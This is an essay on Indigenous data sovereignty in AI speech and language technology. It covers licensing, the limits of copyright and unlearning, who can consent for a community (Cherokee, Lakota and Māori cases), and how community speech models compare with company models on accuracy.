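Copyright lets the author of a work, or whoever arranged a recording, stop others from copying it. It does not cover the sounds, words or grammar of a language such as te reo Māori, and these are mostly what a speech model learns.

The right to enforce copyright often belongs to an outsider. A missionary society or university that made a recording may own it, while the speaker's family owns nothing. Mahelona complains that holders even cite copyright as a reason not to share data with the communities it came from. In the Meta case, Meta apparently broke the Bible provider's terms, so the provider had a clearer claim than the people whose voices Meta used.

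Copyright also expires, while a guardian's duties to descendants have no end date. New Zealand's Copyright Act of 1994 protected sound recordings for 50 years. Under that term, a tape that Te Hiku made and broadcast in 1991 would lose protection at the end of 2041, when many of the speaker's grandchildren would still be alive.

Some countries also allow text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, without the copyright owner's permission. A 2019 European Union directive lets research organisations mine any work they can lawfully access, and a contract cannot take that right away. A community licence that bans mining could therefore be unenforceable against a European university. Companies may also mine these works unless the rights holder has opted out, for example with a notice that software can read. Japan permits data analysis for commercial purposes too,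 unless it would unreasonably harm the copyright owner.

The European rule gives a machine-readable notice legal weight that a label lacks. A community that owns the copyright in its recordings could use such a notice to bar commercial developers from using them, but if someone else owns the copyright, the community would have to persuade that owner to post the notice.

Privacy law does not fill the gap, because it protects individuals. New Zealand's Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy, and the country has no law on Māori data sovereignty, according to Kukutai. Federally recognised tribes in the United States can restrict data collection on their reservations, but Michael Running Wolf told Context that this power ends at the reservation border and that collectors can work without the tribe noticing. Article 31 of the UN Declaration is broad enough to cover much of this material,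 but it does not give communities a court where they can sue a company. The New Zealand Human Rights Commission's *AI and Digital Technologies* calls for Māori data sovereignty to be a foundation of any national approach to AI.

### Asking for the data back

The Algonquian Dictionaries Project has spent more than 20 years building online dictionaries with speakers of related languages from the Atlantic coast to the Rocky Mountains. It keeps the databases on secure servers in Canada, with separate access for each language group. In 2023 two research teams asked for its data, and their requests had very different outcomes.

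A team of computer scientists working on machine translation failed to interest Indigenous organisations in its project. When a dictionary's editors later told the team's students that they needed permission to use it, the team mined all of its trilingual example sentences anyway. A group of European linguists explained what they wanted and drafted a restrictive agreement that followed OCAP. The Indigenous group they approached declined, partly because of its experience with the computer scientists, and the linguists left Algonquian languages out of their study.

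The project found out by luck in October 2023, when one of the dictionary's co-editors was in the audience at a conference where the team presented its work and claimed to have collaborated with the Indigenous group. The Indigenous organisations and four editors then sent a joint letter demanding that the team delete the data from every repository, corpus and backup and stop using the word "collaboration". Azin, Caudill and colleagues (2026) cite the demand in *IKTRACE* as an example of the CARE principles in practice. It shows a community asserting authority, but the letter relied on principles and professional embarrassment, and its senders could not check whether every copy was gone.

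The dictionaries now carry a notice that prohibits data mining and scraping. The first draft prohibited them "without permission", but the project dropped those words because it had no staff to handle requests. It also halted some of its work on open access and on making the dictionaries easier for other software to use. These changes probably hurt other users more than scrapers.

### Why a model keeps what it has learned

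A deleted recording still influences a model trained on it because each training example slightly changes the model's numbers, and later examples build on those changes. No single number holds a particular recording, and nobody can simply subtract its effect.

For example, suppose a model is a single number that starts at 0, and each training example moves it halfway towards a target. Recording A, which the community later withdraws, has a target of 10, and recording B has a target of 4.

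- Training on A and then B: 0 → 5 → 4.5
- Training on B alone: 0 → 2

A moved the number up by 5. Subtracting 5 from the final 4.5 gives −0.5 instead of the correct 2, because A also changed B's starting point. In a model with 1.55 billion numbers trained on 680,000 hours of audio, every later step also depends on the earlier ones.

Researchers have developed "unlearning" methods, which adjust a finished model to suppress what it learned from chosen examples. These methods take less computing than retraining, but it is hard to prove that the model retains nothing from those examples. Regulators can go further and order a company to destroy the model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete the models it had developed from its users' photos and videos. Everalbum had misled its own customers, and no Indigenous people has a comparable order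 against a speech model.

In the Hugging Face thread *Māori language governance & removal*, a user called mmitchell proposed working with Māori on how developers may use their data and releasing a new version of Whisper, retrained without it. A Hugging Face staff member replied that only OpenAI could do this because only OpenAI had the training data.

The staff member offered a workaround. Before Whisper writes a transcript, it predicts the language of the audio. If a user sets the probability of "Māori" to zero, the model will never select Māori as the language to transcribe in. This doesn't change what the model has learned, and each user would have to choose to apply it. Mahelona joined the thread to say that Te Hiku wanted to know what data OpenAI had used, where it came from and how OpenAI had obtained it, and was not asking for access to the data.

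### Whom restrictive licences keep out

Critics can point out that restrictive licences mostly restrain people who would have behaved well anyway. OpenAI trained on te reo Māori without signing anything, while a student who wants to use Te Hiku's API has to sign an agreement and may wait for a busy team to reply. Small developers suffer most, because they cannot afford a lawyer to read the terms and must comply with several licences at once when they combine datasets, so many of them find it easier to use OpenAI's Whisper.

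Restricting access to data also makes claims harder to check. Duncan and colleagues built a Māori speech test of 4,835 sentences from 37 speakers and used it to compare Te Hiku's models with Whisper. They collaborate with others who work on Māori speech but keep the test private to protect the language community's sovereignty, so outsiders cannot rerun the comparison without Te Hiku's permission.

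Some of the criticism comes from Māori, including Taiuru, who argues that Māori may be the worst offenders in commercialising the language. Taiuru cites translators who created Māori terms for phones and printers but did not share them, and an online dictionary that charges its users. Taiuru thinks people object only when outsiders threaten a Māori-owned business. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a licence protects a language or a company's market position.

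Defenders of the licences reply that openness also harms speakers. Jones, Mahelona and colleagues (2025), in *Kaitiaki*, argue that the usual case for open data ignores its harm to Indigenous peoples. One harm is that open data spreads mistakes. FLEURS, an open speech dataset that developers use to test models in about a hundred languages, has only four Māori speakers, and Duncan and colleagues judged the pronunciation of two of them poor. The translator rendered "heavy" in "heavy traffic" as *taumaha*, which means physically or emotionally heavy. Anyone can copy these sentences into a new product, and they can't be withdrawn.

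*Swivuriso* (2025) is a large South African speech dataset whose developers chose an open Creative Commons licence because they valued openness. They acknowledge that such licences often fail to protect local agency and Indigenous knowledge, and they think dataset creators should now also explain how they treat the community.

Some people will not release data without a licence they trust. Rajab and colleagues describe an earlier project that collected more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo, with English translations. Its team could not release them because no African-centred licence existed that would benefit the people who had created the data. Even a restrictive licence would have given researchers some access to the sentences.

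The critics are right about the delays, and the Esethu licence avoids most of them by letting researchers use the data without asking permission. That works better for sentences from a government magazine than for interviews with elders, where how the data is used matters as much as who uses it. For the interviews, it is reasonable to wait for an answer from Kaitaia, provided that someone there has time to give one.

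## Who speaks for the community, and can it refuse?

Te Hiku Media can grant or refuse requests to use its recordings because five iwi own the station and local elders backed its plans before it collected any speech for training. Few peoples have a single body with that standing. More often, several people and organisations can each claim to speak for the community, so an outsider seeking permission can go to whichever seems most likely to give it.

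| Who might decide | Basis of the claim | Whom the decision may overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Tribal government | Members elect it, and it can pass laws and sign contracts | Other tribes that share the language, and people without citizenship |
| Elders | They know the language best, and custom often gives them authority | Younger members and learners |
| Media or language organisation | Its staff know the recordings and the software, and speakers trust it | Members who dislike its methods or never use it |
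| Urban organisation | It serves members in the cities where many of them live | The nations those members belong to, which did not appoint it |
| Individual speaker | The voice and the story are hers | Relatives and others whose language or history she shares |

In a review of writing on tribal data sovereignty, Diaz (2026) advises projects to identify the decision-makers before requesting any data, and to establish which decisions need formal approval. This is sound advice, but it assumes the community agrees on both points.

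### The Cherokee Nation's route through government

The Cherokee Nation in Oklahoma has an elected principal chief and council, so an outsider at least knows whom to ask. In October 2024 Principal Chief Chuck Hoskin Jr. ordered a task force to study AI, data sovereignty and cybersecurity. Its nine members were all tribal officials, including the chief information officer, the chief of staff and the attorney general.

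In *Report of the Artificial Intelligence, Data Sovereignty, and Cybersecurity Task Force*, Starr, Bunch and colleagues recommended a committee to vet AI tools, partly because staff were already using AI note-taking apps with no assurance that their makers would protect the data or respect the Nation's sovereignty. Vendors would fill in a questionnaire about their data sources, the role of human oversight and the worst outcome they could realistically expect. The Nation would also publish a web page explaining any AI that affected services to citizens.

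Hoskin signed the Nation's first AI policy in August 2025. According to the article *Cherokee Nation signs first AI policy, vows to protect language, culture* on the tribe's news site Anadisgoi, the committee can approve, prohibit or limit a tool, and any AI use of the Cherokee language needs the backing of fluent speakers. The second rule matters because fluent speakers are a small minority of citizens and could easily be outvoted. It is less clear who chooses the speakers, how many must agree, or what happens if they disagree. The task force had proposed a chair, a governance manager, "AI stewards" and a legal adviser for the committee, with no seat reserved for a speaker, an elder or an ordinary citizen.

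Some choices also require knowledge that a technology committee doesn't have. One Cherokee project uses AI scanning to make 3D-printed turtle shells for stomp dances, which spares the turtles. Officials can judge whether the software is secure, but the dancers are better placed to judge whether a printed shell is an acceptable substitute.

The government's claim to represent citizens is weaker on a subject most of them know little about. In a study that Anadisgoi cites, 74 per cent of the Cherokee citizens who took part were unfamiliar with AI or had only a surface-level understanding of it. These citizens can vote for leaders they trust, but they can give those leaders little guidance on speech models.

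The task force also recommended putting the Cherokee citizen ID on every record of citizen data. This could help the Nation see whom its services miss, which was one of the chief's stated aims. It would also make it easier to combine all the records that different departments hold on one person, which a citizen might object to even if the council approved.

The policy covers the Cherokee Nation's own departments and operations, not outside developers. The Nation also does not speak for every Cherokee speaker, since the United States recognises two other Cherokee tribes, the Eastern Band in North Carolina and the United Keetoowah Band in Oklahoma. If one tribal government turned a developer down, the developer could approach another.

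A government that can refuse to share language materials can also choose to share them. *The Power of Language* (Hoskin, 2026) presents a new online Language Hub with lessons and recordings for Cherokee citizens and the general public. Citizens who think this gives too much away can raise it with their council or vote against the chief. People who read sentences aloud for Common Voice don't have those options.

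### Members who live elsewhere

About 84 per cent of the members of Te Hiku's iwi live outside the Far North, according to *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora*. The elders' meeting that set the station's direction took place on a marae in the region, so most members could not easily have attended. Members who live away may have different interests from those at home. Someone raising children in Auckland may care most about a good learning app, while an elder in Kaitaia may care most about who hears the old tapes. The station's online platform gives scattered members access to the recordings, but access alone does not give them a say in decisions.

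Federal policy helped to create the same situation in the United States. Partners In Health's *Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (2024) describes how relocation programmes in the 1950s pushed Native people off reservations with broken promises of housing and jobs in the cities. *Lighting The Way For Those Not Here* (Gupta, Stephenson and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 70 per cent of Indigenous people now live in urban areas.

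Most writing on Indigenous data sovereignty assumes a nation with a territory and a government. Locklear, Korver-Glenn and Echo-Hawk (2025) argue in *Resisting the Institutional Hold* that this assumption often leaves out people who live off reservations, some of whom are not formally members of their nations. Universities can then ask to keep data about urban Indigenous people on their own servers, and some do. The researchers ran into this problem in their own study of urban Indigenous housing.

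Urban Indigenous organisations can also hold such data. The Tucson Indian Center in Arizona has served Native people in the city since 1963, with primary care, diabetes prevention, job training and emergency housing. Baysa, Lopez and Fred write in *Governing Our Data on Our Own Terms* that for years nearly all the data the center collected was "designed to answer someone else's questions". Its intake forms, satisfaction surveys and reporting measures all served that purpose, and the center is now reworking how it governs them around Indigenous values. Magee, Gurule and Echo-Hawk (2023), of the Urban Indian Health Institute in Seattle, want communities to govern data at every stage, from collection to analysis and publication.

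An urban organisation has a good claim over records of its own services. Its claim over a nation's language or songs is much weaker, because it serves people from many nations, none of which chose it to represent them. Suppose the Tucson center wanted to train a model on intake forms to predict who would miss appointments. A Navajo patient could reasonably expect a say, both directly and through the center. Whether the Navajo Nation should also have a say is less clear, particularly if she moved to the city partly to get away from its politics. If the model compared patients by tribe, the Nation's claim would be stronger, because the conclusions would concern Navajo people in general.

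### The Lakota recordings

The Standing Rock Sioux Tribe, whose reservation straddles North and South Dakota, is in a dispute with the Lakota Language Consortium over recordings of Lakota elders. The tribal government is challenging agreements that individual speakers signed. The Consortium is a non-profit that publishes dictionaries, textbooks and apps. Two non-Native people, Jan Ullrich and Wilhelm Meya, founded it, though most of its board is now Native. The dispute began over teaching materials, but developers of speech AI want the same kind of recordings.

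In 2005, Ullrich started working on the consortium's dictionary with Delores Taken Alive, a fluent elder at Standing Rock. Schafer (2024) reports in *Standing Rock to sue to gain Lakota language materials* that the tribe at first saw the work as a way to revive the language. In August 2020, after Delores's death, her grandson Ray Taken Alive asked for recordings of her. Ray says Ullrich told him that sharing them would require a grant.

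Taken Alive, who teaches high school Lakota, began posting his own lessons on Facebook, based on his grandmother's teaching. He then received a copyright notice, which he understood as an order not to use his own language. Nobody can copyright a language, but the consortium owns its teaching materials. In the Lakota Language Reclamation Project's *Ochethi Shakowin Data Sovereignty*, one writer describes turning a chapter of the consortium's grammar book, which the writer regarded as Lakota intellectual property, into an online lesson. Copying a chapter is a much clearer infringement than passing on a grandmother's sayings, but Schafer does not specify which material the notice to Taken Alive covered.

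The tribe banned the consortium and its founders from the reservation in May 2022. In March 2023 Ullrich, Meya and Alex Fire Thunder, an Oglala Lakota who was then the consortium's director, complained to South Dakota's education authorities about Taken Alive and his wife, a school principal. They accused the couple of a malicious campaign to defame them. Taken Alive says they were trying to take away the couple's teaching licences. The board ruled for the couple that June.

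Nine tribes wrote letters supporting the couple, including eight of the nine in South Dakota. The exception was the Oglala Sioux Tribe, which had supported the consortium before and has three schools on its Pine Ridge reservation that work with it. The letters defended two teachers, so they are weaker evidence of what the nine tribes think about who should own the recordings. Lakota people also disagree about the language itself. NPR, the US public radio network, has reported that some want a standard form that is easier to teach, and others want to keep the many ways of writing and speaking it. Anyone building a Lakota speech recogniser would have to take a side by choosing a spelling for the transcripts.

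In October 2024 Standing Rock's council voted to sue for the recordings and anything made from them. The Lakota Language Consortium did not answer Schafer's questions, but it gave its side in the tribe's own court in May 2026. In its *Motion to Dismiss* (2026), it argues first that the tribe's contract claims are too late because they are more than six years old. The tribe replies that these time limits do not apply when a government sues. If the consortium wins on this point, most of the case could end, as the Havasupai case did, without a ruling on whose consent counted.

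The consortium's other main argument is that speakers signed releases in return for payment, which the tribe's complaint puts at up to $50 an hour for Delores Taken Alive. A release from 2007 gives the consortium "unrestricted permission" to copyright, use or publish the speaker's recordings in all current or future formats, and the complaint includes nine others with the same wording. Terms this broad would arguably cover training a speech model, which few of the signers can have had in mind.

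The tribe relies on its Cultural Resource Code of 2015, which makes cultural resources found on tribal land the tribe's property and bans their sale on the reservation. The code's definition of these resources may include "intangible resources that represent the Lakota/Dakota language" and oral history. The consortium replies that, on this reading, a member would need the council's permission to sell a traditional story, license a recording of drum songs or earn money dubbing a film into Lakota. It wants the court to apply the code only to works that the tribe has created, bought or received as gifts.

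The film example is a serious objection, because a rule meant to restrain an outside publisher would also bind Lakota artists. But the consortium's narrower reading would leave the tribe powerless whenever an outsider signs up elders one at a time, which is how the consortium obtained these recordings. A better code might let members sell their own work but require the council's approval before an outside organisation acquires broad rights to many speakers' recordings.

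The consortium also says that in October 2022 it sent the tribe all 12 recordings at issue, with a permanent, royalty-free licence to use them. If so, Standing Rock can already play them to learners. But a licence does not make the tribe the owner of the recordings or let it stop the consortium from licensing them to others. The consortium's website promised that the tribes would eventually own all the data. *Speaking Authorship*, a law review article about the case, objects that the consortium received millions of dollars in federal grants that Indigenous-led organisations could have used, and that outsiders have often recorded speakers and then claimed sole copyright in the resulting teaching materials.

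That article is about treating the speakers as joint authors, which would change who could give permission. Under US copyright law, each joint author can generally use a work and let others use it without the co-author's agreement. Delores Taken Alive's heirs might then have been free to publish her recordings, unless she had signed away that right. The tribe would still have had no say, and the consortium could still have licensed the recordings to a developer.

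### When "yes" does not mean agreement

The value of a signed release depends on the conversation that led to it. Hutchinson and colleagues discuss gratuitous concurrence in research interviews, where a person says yes to an outsider's question without accepting or understanding it. This can also undermine consent, because a consent form is a series of direct questions. People may say yes to be polite, to show they are willing to cooperate, or to end an uncomfortable exchange. Refusing is even harder when the outsider is offering a fee.

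Australian courts had to deal with this long before AI developers did. In *R v Anunga* (1976), the Northern Territory's Supreme Court gave police guidelines for questioning Aboriginal suspects. Officers were to avoid leading questions, and to ask suspects to explain the caution in their own words instead of asking whether they had understood it.

The same technique works for speech data. Asking "You're happy for us to use this to train our software, aren't you?" encourages people to say yes. It is better to ask "Who might hear your voice after we leave, and what could they do with it?", because the person can't just say yes, and a confused reply shows the researcher what still needs explaining. It also helps to explain what would happen if the person refused, including whether she would still be paid for her time, and to come back for the answer several days later.

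Surveys can check for the habit of agreeing by asking people about both a statement and its opposite. Suppose 80 per cent of people agree that a community's recordings should be open to everyone, and 70 per cent of the same group agree that the community should keep them closed. The figures add up to 150 per cent, so at least half must have agreed with both statements. A researcher who had asked only the first question would have reported strong support for open release.

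Yarning avoids much of the problem because nobody has to answer a direct question. People can tell a story about the last research team that visited, and others in the group can pick up the worry in it. But groups create their own pressures. A young woman may not want to contradict her uncle in front of everyone, so she also needs a private way to withdraw later, preferably through a community member she trusts. Even then, however good the questions are, an interviewer can only learn what the people in the room think, and 12 individual answers don't amount to a collective decision by their people.

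### Reasons to refuse

Free, prior and informed consent means little unless people can say no, but many projects treat refusal as a delay on the way to agreement. The Relational Futures project in Australia, which combined surveys with yarning circles, asked Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people what they thought of AI before asking how they would like to see it built. *No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility* (Carlson and Worrell, 2026) reports limited trust in AI and, in many cases, a clear willingness to refuse it.

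Participants' reasons included worries that automated decisions in welfare and health would be harder to see and challenge, and that AI would fill gaps in services that governments had not funded properly. Australia's Robodebt scheme had already used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. Participants also raised environmental costs and the flattening of Indigenous knowledge.

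The researchers then tested a friendlier idea, an "AI Elder" that might help people reconnect with their culture. Participants asked who it would speak for and who it would answer to. Their objection would apply even if the software made no mistakes, because an elder's authority comes from relationships and obligations that a program cannot have. The project was designed as a first qualitative record of Indigenous views on AI, so it cannot show how common these views are among Indigenous Australians.

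The linguist Steven Bird, who has worked for years with Aboriginal communities in northern Australia, questions whether developers are offering the right thing. He argues that people in many small language communities already use English or another widely shared language with offices, shops and strangers, and speak their own language mainly with each other. They may not need software that turns the local language into text, and may have more use for help in bringing children or newcomers into conversation. Hutchinson and colleagues cite a question that Bird raised with Dean Yibarbuk about what learners of an oral language need from technology that does not rely on writing.

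Bird's argument is a good reason to ask communities first, but it does not show that they will turn speech technology down. Hutchinson and colleagues mention a survey of six communities that speak creoles (languages that grew out of contact between other languages), which found that interest in language technology varied. They also report that speech tools are the language technology that both experts and communities most want for creoles, because these languages are mainly spoken.

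A community can also refuse part of a system. Developers could design a speech recogniser to leave some speech untranscribed, such as a ceremony, a mourning song or a language whose speakers do not want machines to process it. This would make it harder for police or employers to search recordings of people who had never agreed to it. But software has to identify a song before it can skip it, which means analysing the audio and perhaps training on similar songs. Switching off the microphone is simpler and gives more protection.

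Cunningham and colleagues treat the choice of which languages a system supports, and how it handles speech it does not support, as a form of language policy. Who makes these decisions matters a great deal. A company that sends an Indigenous caller to an English-only telephone menu has refused her language and left her worse off, but her community protects something it values when it decides that no machine should transcribe its ceremonies.

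### What a veto costs members who want the tool

Community leaders may refuse a tool that other members need. A hard-of-hearing member might depend on captions for the local radio station, and a parent in a distant city might have no other way to hear the language spoken. If four elders and a council chair turn down a speech recogniser, both go without it, though neither had a vote. One participant in the Relational Futures project worried most about being "left behind", and so wanted Indigenous people involved in designing AI. Leaders can also refuse for bad reasons, such as rivalry with the family that proposed the project.

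Supporters of a veto can answer that a community can reverse a refusal later, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. This argument holds for most decisions about release. It is weaker for recording, because the last fluent speakers may die before the community reverses its refusal. A community can record its elders now, keep the files under its own control, and decide later whether to train a model on them.

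Defenders of the community's veto can also point out that removing it seldom lets the parent or the hard-of-hearing listener decide. The decision usually passes to a university or a company, which may build something else or nothing. This argument is strong when a large developer would otherwise decide, but weaker when a community member wants to build the tool herself with her own voice and those of relatives who agree. Her council has a much better case for stopping her from using the tribal archive than for stopping her from making recordings on her own phone.

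A veto is easier to accept when it comes with reasons and a date for reconsidering it. Te Hiku's language specialists could hold back a faulty model without ending the project because they identified a fault that engineers could repair. Developers know what to change when the objection is "the transcripts misspell our dialect," and what to leave out when it is "these songs are not for outsiders." Reasons also give community members who disagree with the veto something to argue against.

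The case for a veto also depends on what the developer wants to use. It is strongest for ceremonies and elders' life stories, where a mistake would expose people who cannot consent. It is much weaker for sentences from a school textbook that anyone can buy, because a refusal would protect little and could deprive learners of a useful tool.

Members who live far away could still take part in these decisions. Te Hiku has streamed events live since 2014, and it could use livestreams to let members hear the elders' reasons and reply before it decides on a contested release. An online vote would need a reliable list of who belongs to each iwi, and elders who dislike computers would need another way to take part.

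## How well do the projects perform, and can they last?

An accurate speech recogniser helps nobody if the people it was built for never use it, and one that does help people for several years can still disappear when a grant ends. Communities and funders therefore need separate evidence on accuracy, on benefit and on whether a project can last, but most of the published evidence is about accuracy.

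### Accuracy, and on whose recordings

Te Hiku Media reports transcription accuracy of 92 per cent for te reo Māori and 82 per cent for speech that mixes Māori and English, figures Lee also gives. At those rates, a 1,000-word transcript would contain about 80 errors for a Māori interview and about 180 for a bilingual one. Such a transcript is good enough for searching an archive or drafting captions, but it needs checking before publication. RNZ's *Why Google Maps can't pronounce Māori place names* (2024) also applies the 92 per cent transcription figure to tools that give feedback on pronunciation and turn text into speech, although evaluators measure these tasks in different ways.

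Peter-Lucas Jones said in RNZ's announcement of the archive agreement that Te Hiku's tools transcribe Māori better than those of the big technology companies. Checking such a claim requires running all the systems on the same recordings. Duncan and colleagues did this with two versions of Whisper, Meta's earlier Massively Multilingual Speech system, and two versions of their own model, using the station's private test, Te Taumata. The part of the test that matters most to the station has recordings of four native speakers born before 1930, who mostly learned Māori in homes without English. Other parts cover younger first-language speakers, second-language learners, New Zealand English, and community meetings where people switch languages.

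Separate results for each kind of speech showed changes that an overall average could have hidden. As the station's model improved on the native speakers, it got slightly worse on younger first-language speakers and on bilingual speech. The team accepted this because the elders' speech had priority. A school that wanted captions for teenagers' lessons might have chosen differently.

As Te Hiku's model improved on Te Taumata, a test of native speakers, it got steadily worse on FLEURS, the public test that many companies use. FLEURS consists of long, formal sentences translated from Wikipedia and read aloud, and only four of them mention Māori people. Te Taumata consists largely of interviews, where people talk over each other and often reply in a word or two, such as *āe* (yes).

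Each test also gives some developers an advantage. Te Taumata comes from the station's own archive, and its most frequent phrases include place names from the Far North and words connected with iwi radio, so a model trained on that archive has been trained on similar material. Duncan and colleagues acknowledge the northern bias and plan to add other dialects. Meta included FLEURS recordings in the training data for Omnilingual ASR, its system for more than 1,600 languages, so the system's FLEURS score partly reflects training on similar sentences.

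An invented example shows what goes wrong when people rank figures from different tests.

| Word error rate | Elders' interviews | Wikipedia sentences read aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Community model | 10% | 25% |
| Company model | 20% | 15% |

The community model's error rate is ten points lower for an archive but ten points higher for someone dictating formal text. If each developer publishes only its better figure, the community model appears better, at 10 per cent against 15, and readers cannot tell that the result depends on the use.

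Vendors' accuracy figures need particular care. ElevenLabs' advertisement for its own system, *Free Maori Speech to Text Transcription*, lists a word error rate of 15.6 per cent for Māori on FLEURS, against 36.5 for Whisper and 42.3 for Google's Gemini Flash 2. The page also lists rates of 3.1 per cent on FLEURS and 5.5 per cent on Common Voice. Those two rates probably belong to another language, because Common Voice had no Māori recordings when University of Waikato researchers surveyed the available data for *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*.

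The Waikato report's summary puts Whisper's accuracy on Māori at 96 per cent, but the report gives no error rate for the tests it describes. The researchers read a handful of transcripts and judged them to be very good.

Scoring rules can change the result even on identical recordings. Some evaluators strip accents before they compare a transcript with the correct one. In Māori, this would remove the macrons that mark long vowels, so a system would lose no points for confusing *keke* with *kēkē*.

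### What the large models can do now

General chatbots have caught up quickly on written Māori. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity can now answer questions fluently in the standard form of the language that schools teach and national television uses, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article that Telkom University reposted. The article also reports that the companies scraped the text and audio behind this ability from Māori communities and academics without permission. People can now draft a letter in standard te reo Māori without waiting for a community project to build the tool.

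Omnilingual ASR, which Meta released in November 2025, has similarly increased the number of languages with speech recognition. Keren and colleagues report that it beat the largest Whisper model on 65 of the 81 FLEURS languages that both systems cover. However, its quality varies greatly between languages. The largest model's average character error rate was 3.1 per cent for the 249 languages with more than 50 hours of transcribed training speech, but 18 per cent for the 546 languages with less than ten hours.

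At an 18 per cent character error rate, a five-letter word would be transcribed correctly only 37 per cent of the time if errors were independent (0.82⁵). At 3.1 per cent, it would be correct 85 per cent of the time. Real errors tend to cluster in the same words, so fewer words would be wrong than this suggests, but a typical transcript in one of the 546 languages would still need heavy correction.

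*Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* compared 37 models, some trained specifically on Bambara and some from large companies, on a professional recording of Mali's constitution. The lowest word error rate was 46.76 per cent. Clear, formal reading is about the easiest speech to recognise, so error rates would presumably be higher for people talking in a market. Bambara has millions of speakers, so this result is discouraging for languages with a few thousand.

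Meta paid for some of its data in ways that resemble good community practice. Its contractors aimed to record ten native speakers for an hour each in 350 to 400 languages, or at most 4,000 hours in total. Speakers chose from more than 1,500 prompts and could skip any they disliked. Before it learned from transcripts, the system trained on about 4.3 million hours of untranscribed speech, including a large internal collection that Keren and colleagues describe only briefly. That is more than a thousand times as much audio as the paid speakers supplied, although their transcribed recordings were probably far more useful per hour.

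Working on so many languages at once also led to basic mistakes. Keren and colleagues had proficient speakers check a few samples from each of 206 languages, and the speakers found data filed under the wrong language in 20 of them. A community that records its own speakers is very unlikely to make this mistake. The system also leaves out languages without an established writing system.

### What this leaves for community projects

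Dialect is the clearest gap. Te Taka Keegan told Te Ao Māori News that much of the richness of te reo Māori is in its dialects and is often missing from a general, common form of the language. Companies could learn the dialects too if they had the recordings, but many of those are in iwi archives and family collections. RNZ and Ngā Taonga opened their recordings to Te Hiku after talks with iwi and on agreed conditions. Trust therefore gives a community project access to speech that scrapers cannot reach.

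This advantage may not last. A company can pay individual speakers of a dialect, as Meta's contractors did with hundreds of languages, without needing a tribal body's agreement. A project that justifies its funding only by its accuracy could lose that justification if a large company releases a better model. The stronger justification is that the community can fix faults it cares about and refuse uses it dislikes, as Te Hiku did with the northern "wh" and with companies that wanted to commercialise its data.

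A community can keep sensitive recordings private by running an existing model on its own machines, although such recordings are often given as a reason to build a new one. Meta released versions of Omnilingual ASR small enough for low-power devices, so an archive could transcribe elders' interviews without sending them to anybody. If the archive used a chatbot on a company's servers, whoever runs the chatbot would receive everything the archive entered.

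Keegan's longer-term aim is to have separate large language models for Maniapoto, Tūhoe and other iwi, each owned by the people whose speech it learned from. *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development* illustrates the difficulty. The researchers worked mostly with gaming graphics cards because they wanted to keep both the data and the machines in Hamilton. With that hardware, they could not train a large model from scratch. Meta trained its biggest Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 specialist chips, which would cost US$400 million to US$480 million at US$25,000 to US$30,000 each.

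The researchers instead further trained free models on whatever Māori text they could find, including theses, government documents and machine translations. The results were poor. One model wrote, in Māori, that the governments of India and Asia had signed Te Tiriti o Waitangi, and answered a question about the value of school by repeating the word *momo* until it reached its length limit. Models trained only on English also dropped the macron vowels, so that *tāngata* (people) became "tngata". The models all date from mid-2024 or earlier, so the tests are a poor guide to what a free model can write today.

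A cheaper method, retrieval-augmented generation, leaves the model unchanged. A program splits documents into passages, finds the ones most similar to a question, and gives them to the model with the question. With this method, one model from Mistral and Nvidia gave reasonable answers about a Māori-language article, but most of the others repeated the question, replied that they did not know or produced nonsense. The search step may have been partly at fault, because it used a tool whose vocabulary does not seem to include Māori.

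Retrieval also lets a community keep the passages in a folder it controls. The model isn't trained on the stories, so if a family withdraws one, staff can remove it by deleting the file. Omnilingual ASR similarly handles new languages by imitating a few examples, without changing its weights.

Both methods rely on a model that someone else trained, usually on data used without permission. Te Hiku declined to build a product on Whisper for that reason. A project that applies the same rule to every model can't use either method, so it needs more staff time and computing.

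### Measured effects on speakers, learners and services

Some evidence suggests that people outside Te Hiku use its tools. NZILBB's *Papa Reo* is free software that connects other programs to the station's speech service, and RNZ planned to use the same service. In RNZ's announcement, Honiana Love, chief executive of the archive Ngā Taonga, said the archive had seen the value of the transcription tool for cataloguing and for families who ask for transcripts of recordings. Love was in a good position to judge, but the announcement includes no figures for hours saved or requests answered.

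One of the few measurements for learners concerns pronunciation. Watson, Allen and colleagues (2023) analysed recordings of 304 people giving a *pepeha*, a short formulaic speech in which Māori introduce themselves through their ancestry and home places. They compared marks from trained markers with scores from Arero, a speech recognition platform built to assess spoken Māori. The two sets of marks had a lot in common but were only weakly correlated, so a learner could get a good score from the software and a poor one from a teacher, or the reverse. The study does not show whether anyone's pronunciation improved. Two of its five authors work for Te Hiku.

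The best evidence that a tool changed a service is still the small comparison of wellness checks in the White Mountain Apache programme. Reviews of the field contain far more advice than testing. *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence in digital health for Indigenous populations* (Khan, Bear and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 publications from 2020 to 2025, 15 of which stressed that Indigenous people should take part in designing health AI. The review combines the publications' recommendations into a framework with six themes, including co-design and access to resources, but does not test whether following it improves anyone's care. The review looked for work on ethics and governance, so it would have missed a clinical trial that discussed neither.

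In *AI must be built with Indigenous Knowledges, not against them*, Vidanaarachchi, Perera and colleagues (2026) discuss their broader review of 53 academic studies published between 2012 and 2023. They describe several promising uses, most of them prototypes or trials, such as an app that identifies wildflowers and plays their names in the Nyungar language, and AI-assisted eye screening in Aboriginal medical clinics. The harms are more concrete. An eye-screening tool trained only on data from Chinese clinics wrongly flagged many healthy Aboriginal patients, and a child protection algorithm in New Zealand referred Māori children far more often than the number of actual cases justified.

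Those failures are a good reason to test a system on the people it will affect, but they are weaker evidence for co-design, because better training data might have fixed the eye-screening tool without any community taking part in its design. To separate the effect of co-design from that of better data, researchers would have to compare similar tools built with and without a community's involvement, and neither review describes such a comparison.

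The projects have reasonable excuses for the lack of tests. A language takes decades to recover, so tests run during a two-year grant would detect little. Jobs and control over recordings may be worth having whatever happens to test scores. Large companies mostly publish error rates too, and a small radio station should not have to meet a higher standard than Meta or ElevenLabs.

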